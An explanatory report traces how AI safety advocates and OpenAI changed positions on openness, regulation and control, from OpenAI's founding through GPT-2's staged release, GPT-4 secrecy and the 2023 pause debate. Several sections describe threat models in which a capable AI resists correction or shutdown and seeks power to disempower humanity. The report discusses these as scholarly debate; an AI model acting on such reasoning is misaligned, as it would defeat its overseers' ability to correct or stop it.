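# How AI safety advocates' positions on openness, regulation and control have shifted

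## Who the advocates are and what they disagree about

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that work publicly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. They work in campaign groups, research institutes and some AI companies. Many of them have changed what they ask for since 2015. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, promised openness when it was founded that year but afterwards kept its strongest models proprietary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley set out in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and now wants AI development to stop until researchers know how to make such a system safe.

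Changes like these are easy to misread because the advocates have never been a single group with a shared programme, and some regard others as part of the problem.

Their arguments use a few technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task.

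### The groups

The oldest groups were small research institutes worried about human extinction. MIRI holds that extinction is the default outcome if companies build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future. Its researchers helped start the field of AI governance, and they published on the strategic effects of openness in 2017 and on malicious use of AI in 2018. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and declined to renew its staff's contracts.

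Much of the field's money comes from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz co-founded it and have given away more than $5 billion through their own foundation, for AI and other causes. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among its concerns, and counts more than 570 grants. Some of that money goes to policy work. Groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Oxford institute, focus on how governments and companies should manage the risks.

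Campaign groups want to change law and public opinion. In *Our mission*, the Future of Life Institute opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including the concentration of power. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combines research with advocacy for safety standards and speaks of "societal-scale risks". PauseAI, founded in 2023, also fears extinction, but wants to halt only the largest general-purpose models and would leave almost all existing AI legal.

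Encode worries about a wider range of harms: AI that hurts children, erodes liberty, enables bioweapons or escapes human control. It mostly lobbies for legislation. The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021) reported that Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in California, after joining a successful campaign against a state plan to set bail terms with an algorithm that critics called racially biased.

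Two newer groups share PauseAI's fears but disagree about tactics. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and three of its protesters were arrested in February 2025 after blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI's founders left because PauseAI would not let them break the law. ControlAI lobbies politicians instead, and persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. It also pays for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a single paid collaboration with a video maker drew 1.6 million views, while ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy. The reporting on that dispute comes from Transformer, which has a stake in it because,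 as it discloses, its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy.

Another group is the safety-minded AI companies. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example; OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide its development carefully. The company has argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be at the front. Many campaigners reject this. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained that some people in the field still see certain companies as "good guys", when all the frontier companies are running the same race. People disagree about whether a company that sells frontier models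 can also be a safety advocate. This report counts Anthropic as one because it argues publicly for measures against catastrophic risk, but its commercial interest is a factor to weigh whenever it changes its position.

Several other groups are sometimes allies of the advocates and sometimes opponents. AI ethics researchers are mainly concerned with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, many of them objected that its open letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected present ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the dispute between ethics and safety researchers to a factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while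 ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both groups distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. The division between them is not strict. Encode has crossed it, and Emile Torres, a prominent critic of AI safety who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", has appeared in a Stop AI T-shirt.

Open-source developers publish software, and now model weights, for others to use and change. They mainly worry that a handful of companies will otherwise own the technology. Accelerationists think that delay is the great danger. They argue that AI will save lives, so people owe it to future generations to build it faster. The magazine Prospect quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which condemns "tech ethics" and "risk management", among other things. Leading the Future, a network of US political funds on the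 same side, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda". Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a company that evidently has people on both sides of the debate.

A newer group is the "AI populists", as the writer Jasmine Sun called them when speaking to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. They see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power, and in the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. They can want the same thing as PauseAI for different reasons.

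### Misuse and loss of control

Most arguments among the advocates concern two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or seize power. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large expert review, treats the two separately. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the report lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

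The second danger needs more argument to be credible than the first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the usual case. An AI system far more capable than people might have a goal that its designers did not intend. Whatever the goal, power and resources would probably help to achieve it, and so would preventing anyone from changing the goal or switching the system off. The system would therefore have a reason to disempower humanity even if it had no ill will. The tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

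The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power is often no more useful for a goal than a moderate amount, and that trying to take over the world has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that more power does help with goals that have no natural stopping point, such as maximising something. Another objection is that trained systems may have only a jumble of habits that particular situations trigger, rather than a fixed goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that these habits could still include grabbing resources, since training selects for whatever works. They find the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

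Advocates who mainly fear loss of control and those who mainly fear misuse can favor opposite policies. Suppose a laboratory discovers a technique that makes AI agents follow their operators' instructions far more reliably. Those worried about control will want the laboratory to publish it immediately so that every developer can use it. Those worried about misuse will want the laboratory to withhold it, because it would be just as useful to a terrorist group whose AI agents had been too erratic to trust with a plot.

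Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conflict is common, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they think the conflict can be avoided with measures that reduce one danger without worsening the other, and they emphasize good governance.

Even advocates who share a worry about misuse can want opposite policies, because they may fear different misusers. Keeping the number of copies of a powerful model small makes it harder for a criminal with a rented server to get one, but it also concentrates power in the company or government that holds the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write of people with a near-monopoly on obedient, superhuman AI: "Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

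### Openness, regulation and control

Advocates have changed their positions on three questions, and the word "control" needs some care.

Openness is how much of an AI system its developer makes public, which can include the science, the code, the weights, or access to the finished model. A developer can release some of these without the others. For example, a company can let millions of people use a model over the internet while keeping the weights secret, which lets it watch for abuse and shut out abusers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Outside researchers can examine it closely, and no company can take it away from them. But users can also strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

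Advocates disagree about what regulation should require. Transparency rules are among the lighter options. They make developers publish safety plans and report incidents but do not let the government block a model. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Some advocates want a pause, which would halt training above some level of capability, and some want a ban.

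Control, as a policy question, is authority over who may build, release, use and stop the most capable AI systems. A company's board, a national government or an international body might have it. This differs from the loss of control discussed earlier, which concerns whether any human can steer an AI system. A government could have complete legal authority over a system that nobody can physically stop.

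A person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answers to the others. Someone can want government inspectors to test every frontier model before release, and also want developers to publish the weights of each model that passes. A company can keep its weights secret on safety grounds and lobby against any binding law. Someone else may want strict rules for companies but strongly oppose a government running the most powerful AI itself. Bristow and colleagues treat the danger of open models, the concentration of power in AI companies and the proper amount of individual control as separate points of disagreement, and note that many people hold combinations that fit neither the ethics nor the safety stereotype. Saying that an advocate has become "tougher on AI" therefore means little, because someone who moves towards closed weights may also move towards lighter regulation.

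### How to tell whether a position has changed

Evidence that an advocate has changed position must include an earlier and a later statement, both dated and confirmed to be from the same person, and the reason that person gave for the change.

That check matters because the public face of AI safety has changed a great deal. As Transformer describes it, advocates worked for years mostly behind the scenes, in laboratories, governments and think tanks, and protests, hunger strikes and advertising campaigns came later. Some advocates have hardened their positions, but the typical demand in the news can also become more drastic without anyone changing their mind. This happens when PauseAI, which has called for a pause ever since it began, gets more attention. Somebody who met the subject through Bostrom's institute in 2015 and again through ControlAI's videos in 2026 might therefore overestimate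 how far individual advocates had shifted. The same problem arises on a smaller scale within organisations, since a company may keep its name for ten years and replace most of the people who made its early promises. MIRI is easier to track because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders in 2000, is still among its leading voices.

When the same speaker has changed position, the next step is to identify the kind of change. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) separates disagreements about evidence, about values, and about what policy can usefully achieve at present. The paper discusses the split between researchers who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones, but its categories also apply to changes over time.

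One advocate might hold that developers should publish a model's weights unless the model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. This person supports publishing a weak model in 2019 and opposes publishing a strong one in 2026, applying the same principle to a different model. A second advocate says that no private company should decide alone whether to release a dangerous system, then later accepts a company doing exactly that. With no new fact to explain the shift, this advocate has changed principle. A third still believes in licensing but campaigns for transparency rules because legislators will pass those and won't pass licensing. This advocate has changed their estimate of what is politically possible, but not their principle or their view of the danger.

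Real statements are seldom so clear, and people like to describe a change of principle as a response to events. The best evidence that a speaker really is responding to events is a condition they stated beforehand. If an organisation wrote years ago that it would stop publishing once models reached a certain capability, and models then reached it, the explanation is hard to fault. A reason first given on the day of the change is less convincing, especially if the change also saves the speaker money.

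## OpenAI's promise of openness and its withdrawal, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory co-chaired by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Both men worried about what advanced AI might do to humanity, and about Google, which had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London. In May 2015 Altman had emailed Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and through OpenAI's own posts.

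### The founding argument

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman for the launch, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes the interview at length. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman wanted AI to be free for everyone to use, and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He promised, without exceptions, that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

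Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He wanted to avoid having one AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counter it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2016) quotes this remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as one of OpenAI's motives.

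This argument works only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength and their owners can steer them. It is mainly about misuse and concentrated power, and has little bearing on the risk from an AI that nobody controls.

Altman had been more guarded in private. In June 2015 he told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, expressed some of this caution publicly, telling an interviewer within weeks of the launch that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything.

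### Alexander's objection and Hibbard's reply

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his objection six days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined a group of idealists in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a badly built bomb destroys a hemisphere, and people build two such bombs within a week.

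Alexander objected that Levy and Altman both assumed people could control a superintelligent AI. He did not expect anyone to be able to steer the first one, and wrote that people should celebrate if Dr. Evil could. He replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test one for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins, since skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good needs a head start, and might get one if the best researchers understand the danger and join the careful side. Publishing everything removes that head start, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's unfinished work and run it on a supercomputer.

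How bad this would be depends on whether AI goes through what Alexander called a hard takeoff, a jump from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful within about a month. He conceded that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, there would be many AIs of similar strength, people could adjust them as they went along, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. In a hard takeoff, there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls, so giving everyone a copy would not help.

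Alexander took a hard takeoff seriously for two reasons. Evolution needed about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons, so small differences in intelligence near the human level seem to have enormous effects. The limits on human intelligence also look rather accidental, and one of them, the size of head that fits through a birth canal, doesn't apply to computers. Once researchers had a few basic principles, he suggested, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence by raising the number of simulated neurons in a line of code, and to superintelligence by adding another zero.

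The objection also depends on AI being difficult to control. Alexander pointed out that programs rarely do what their makers want at first, and that Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can correct such errors, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction, so they would have to find its faults while it was still weak. If the research were published openly, Dr. Amoral would use it without waiting for them to find those faults.

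Alexander then asked what danger could justify such a risk. He noted that Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopoly but had lost ground to Apple and Google. Governments can also break up or regulate companies. A monopolist could escape a government only if its AI grew strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone reacted. That would be a hard takeoff, the case in which giving away the research is most dangerous. But this argument leaves out the possibility that a company could gain power over many years without doing anything alarming enough to make a government act.

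In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who was petitioning for open-source AI, expected companies to build subtle persuasion into conversations with their AI systems, first to sell products and political candidates and eventually to control society. He did not trust regulation to prevent this, because AI is so complex that the companies could easily shape the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture). As an example of what secrecy permits, he cited Volkswagen, which could misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. He also asked how anyone would know that the hypothetical "Dr. Good" was good.

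Hibbard also thought a hard takeoff unlikely. The first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions possessed, and the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, so there would be no easy way to multiply the AI's power overnight. The AI would also need knowledge, which takes time to acquire because it comes from interacting with the world. Larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, so scaling up an AI might not be as simple as increasing the number of neurons. All this would make an AI project hard to hide, and governments could find it and stop it if the public demanded it.

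Hibbard was right about the computing resources, but his point also weakens Musk and Altman's case, because publishing the code does not give everyone comparable power if only a few institutions can afford the machines. Hibbard accepted this. He expected a few large AIs, whose owners would use the profits to make them even more intelligent, and he wanted open code so that the public could see what the powerful were doing. His answer to Dr. Amoral is less convincing, since it relies on public outrage to make governments find secret projects in time.

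### Bostrom on what to share and when

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's argument, analysed the question more fully in his 2016 report, which became a journal article in 2017. He distinguished between several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about a laboratory's goals and how it governs itself, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Openness about science and source code is the difficult case.

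Bostrom thought publishing AI software and techniques would probably do good in the short term, because copying software costs almost nothing and more people could use existing techniques. He saw a problem near the end of a race to build superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so the leader's margin shrinks and more teams are close behind.

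Bostrom gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A laboratory nine months ahead of its rivals could finish this work and still be three months ahead. If publication had cut its lead to two months, it could either switch on the AI with a third of the safety work done or finish the work and let a less careful rival get four months ahead. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less effective. Only a laboratory with a large lead could use a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and still stay ahead.

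More rivals add to the danger even when each is fairly responsible. If each has an independent 10% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is about 27% with three rivals (1 − 0.9³) and about 88% with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The argument for closing the research assumes that a few months can decide who reaches superintelligence first and that being first matters a great deal. It does not require AI to go from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence in a month. It also assumes that the leader will use the lead to work on safety. If the leader uses it to sell products instead, closing the research has made nobody safer.

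Bostrom also saw advantages in a close race. A small group would be less likely to capture the benefits of AI, which was why Musk wanted such a race. Bostrom thought that outsiders with access to a system might be especially useful for safety, because a laboratory can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works. But he doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw, and competition among many humans had done little to protect other hominid species.

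A laboratory could also share its work at first and stop later. Bostrom thought that this might bring the early benefits of openness without the later disadvantages, since anything published early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. But a laboratory that can reverse its policy of openness has not committed to sharing anything. If OpenAI stopped sharing, those who backed it as a protection against monopoly would lose that protection when they most needed it.

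### "Totally OK to not share the science"

OpenAI's leaders had by then agreed among themselves to do roughly this. On 2 January 2016, someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Sutskever replied within the hour and did not dispute the essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment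 purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

The email is good evidence that safety was a real reason for OpenAI's later secrecy, because Sutskever gave that reason years before he needed it. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to openness. Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier that everything would be available to everyone, but Sutskever's case for sharing was that it would attract staff. Bostrom also noted that researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Sutskever did not specify how close to advanced AI OpenAI would have to be before it stopped publishing, which left the decision to OpenAI.

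In March 2016 Brockman drafted a more careful public statement for a fact-checker at Wired magazine. OpenAI was giving away its research for now and might later hold back something dangerous, but it would always give away the benefits. This was a much weaker promise than Altman's, because people who have the code can use it without OpenAI's permission but would have to wait for OpenAI to hand over the benefits.

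OpenAI soon had a financial reason for secrecy as well. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a competitive laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In January 2018 Karpathy, who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. If it went on publishing, he wrote, it might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it on a larger scale. Karpathy had an interest in the argument, because he wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right".

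Two months later Altman circulated a draft of the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI still displays. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits OpenAI to spreading the benefits widely. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It promised to share more safety and policy research instead, much as Bostrom had recommended.

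The Charter made clear in April 2018 that OpenAI no longer planned to release everything. It gives no competitive reason for publishing less, although OpenAI's leaders had just read a competitive argument for it. Sutskever's email shows that the safety argument came before the competitive one.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first acted on that sentence on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full version's weights, the training code and the dataset (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

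OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Sutskever's email had been about a hard takeoff, which nobody thought GPT-2 was about to cause. So although the announcement quoted the Charter, OpenAI was closing its work earlier than the 2016 plan implied and because of a different danger. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew others could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

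In May OpenAI named its method staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse after each.

| 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
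| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI also gave the larger versions to outside researchers, and some of their results were worrying. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

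Detection was also difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output but would be of little use alone. If 1% of the texts on a website were synthetic and a detector were wrong about 5% of texts of either kind, then among 10,000 texts it would correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people. About five out of six flagged texts would therefore be human-written.

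OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because the last increase in size seemed to add little. Readers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The company had also found no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored public forums and saw some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill. They attributed this talk to the publicity around the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They admitted that monitoring forums would miss a capable criminal group or a government.

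Withholding GPT-2 was also becoming pointless, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could not work once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version.

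Many researchers had disliked the policy from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, called it counterproductive in a discussion that VentureBeat reported. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they had not been confident the model would do more good than harm. The digital rights group EFF objected to the publicity. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the launch, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted those headlines and had withheld the model to make its work seem important, a theory that KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai thought the case for release had received too little careful attention and tried to make it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), without claiming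 to know the right answer. OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

The fears about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called them "a misplaced worry", though he said the episode taught OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from their use. The decision to delay releasing the weights is still the clearest case of OpenAI acting for safety reasons. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, described the harms it feared, and released the weights when those harms did not appear. Publicity may also have been a motive, but it does not explain nine months of tests and reports.

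### GPT-3 and GPT-4

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would stay in charge, but OpenAI now had investors to repay and needed to sell its best models to do so.

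In June 2020 OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, while OpenAI kept the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights anyway; and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API.

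OpenAI listed revenue first and misuse last, which suggests its priorities. By citing running costs, it also conceded that giving the model away would have empowered mainly large companies, which was far from the hopes of 2015. OpenAI had held GPT-2 back until it had evidence about the harm, but it set no schedule or test for releasing GPT-3's weights.

Still, the safety reason was genuine. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and shut out state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

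By 2022 OpenAI was considering using openness to hold back competitors. On 1 October Altman emailed the board proposing an open model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware. He wanted to release it "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the developer Stability AI. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) published the passage after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman evidently did not much fear what the public would do with a model like GPT-3. OpenAI did release the weights of some other systems, including the speech recogniser Whisper, but after GPT-2 it released no open-weight language model until 2025, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

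With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped sharing the science as well. The 98-page paper introducing the model disclosed nothing about the training data, as Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*. It also left out the model's size and the computing power used in training. Bostrom's distinction matters here, because withholding weights keeps a finished model away from people who might misuse it, while withholding the method mainly hinders other laboratories that have the money to build their own. Withholding the method therefore protects the developer's lead, which helps safety in the way Bostrom described if the developer slows down to be careful, and helps the business either way.

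Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave The Verge two reasons for the company's reduced openness. The field was competitive, and GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build. He also said that AI would eventually be extremely powerful. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," which Fortune (2023) and many others repeated. He argued that open-sourcing AGI did not make sense if it was going to be so potent. In the fuller text of the interview at downes.ca, he said he expected this to be completely obvious to everyone within a few years.

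In other interviews, Sutskever was clearer about why OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 secret at the time. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported him as saying that the reason was primarily competitive. In April, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that open source prevents the builders of AI from concentrating power in their own hands. He thought open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible, but added that current capabilities were not that high.

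Sutskever's confession is also odd in light of the 2016 email. He believed then that OpenAI should share its work at first and stop later, and by 2023 it had stopped. This was consistent with his earlier view but contradicted Altman's promise that everyone would have whatever OpenAI developed.

### Algorithms that leak

Alexander revisited his old objection in August 2026, in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he had opposed OpenAI's original plan because "we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". He and others had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without being able to build the next, better one. Alexander finds this less frightening and is now neutral about open weights.

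The footnote is candid and mostly fair to Alexander's 2015 essay. The essay did mention scale, but as a number that a programmer could change. In it, Dr. Amoral already has a supercomputer and needs only the plans. OpenAI's own scientists thought similarly at first. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still needed powerful ideas and that massive computing clusters "play a less important role", but a year and a half later he was asking for nearly ten times as many processors.

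Still, not everyone could say "we didn't know". Hibbard's reply in March 2016 had centred on computing power, and Bostrom had pointed out that if all laboratories shared their algorithms, those with the most hardware would have the advantage. Alexander's correction also does little to weaken Bostrom's worry about a close race. A published method is still valuable to anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, and in 2023 that meant OpenAI's competitors.

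## The 2023 calls for a pause

In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI's launch, people who feared advanced AI and people who were building it signed the same open letter, which Galef (2015) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), recommended only more research on making AI do what people want, and did not require companies to change anything. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, DeepMind's three founders, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

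Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Under these, which went further, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI that could rapidly improve itself should face "strict safety and control measures". But the principles named no law or regulator to enforce this, and they set no limit on what anyone could build. According to the twentieth, in a sentence the institute returned to in 2023, advanced AI might transform life on Earth, so people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources".

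### Why advocates did not try to slow AI

Many advocates hardly discussed slowing AI down, even when they expected it to kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led a small research group called AI Impacts, collected the reasons they had given her. She published them in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), three weeks after ChatGPT came out.

One reason was that advocates feared helping less careful rivals. They had most influence over American companies that already took safety seriously, so criticism and regulation might slow those companies and leave the lead to reckless ones, or to China. Advocates also feared alienating AI researchers, many of whom were their friends and would decide how seriously the laboratories took safety. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected a push for regulation to fail, and to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons,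 weirdos, Luddites". Others thought delay was futile. Yudkowsky had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace also suspected less admirable motives, such as the hope that AI would arrive in time to save the advocates from dying of old age.

Public campaigning also risked making AI safety a partisan cause. In 2023, Holly Elmore, who favoured campaigning, described a worst case in which Donald Trump says he wants to pause AI and his opponents start to identify with the accelerationists overnight.

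### Grace's answers

Grace first argued that societies often hold back useful technologies, contrary to the idea that nobody can. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning. Commercial pressure can also be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

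She answered the worry about rivals with some simple game theory. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one builds, the builder takes everything the other has. This is an arms race, and building is always the better choice. Grace then added a 50% chance that everyone loses everything if anybody builds. A player can now expect these results:

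| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

A player who builds alone is equally likely to gain ten units or lose ten, and gives up one unit either way. Each player's best choice is then to do whatever the rival does, so two rivals who can talk to each other have good reason to stop together. With these payoffs, the game remains an ordinary arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Above 90%, a player should hold back even if the rival builds.

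Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. Extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of the research, and a larger loss would lower the 45% figure. The argument's weakness is that players act on the danger they perceive, so a laboratory that thinks disaster very unlikely will still race.

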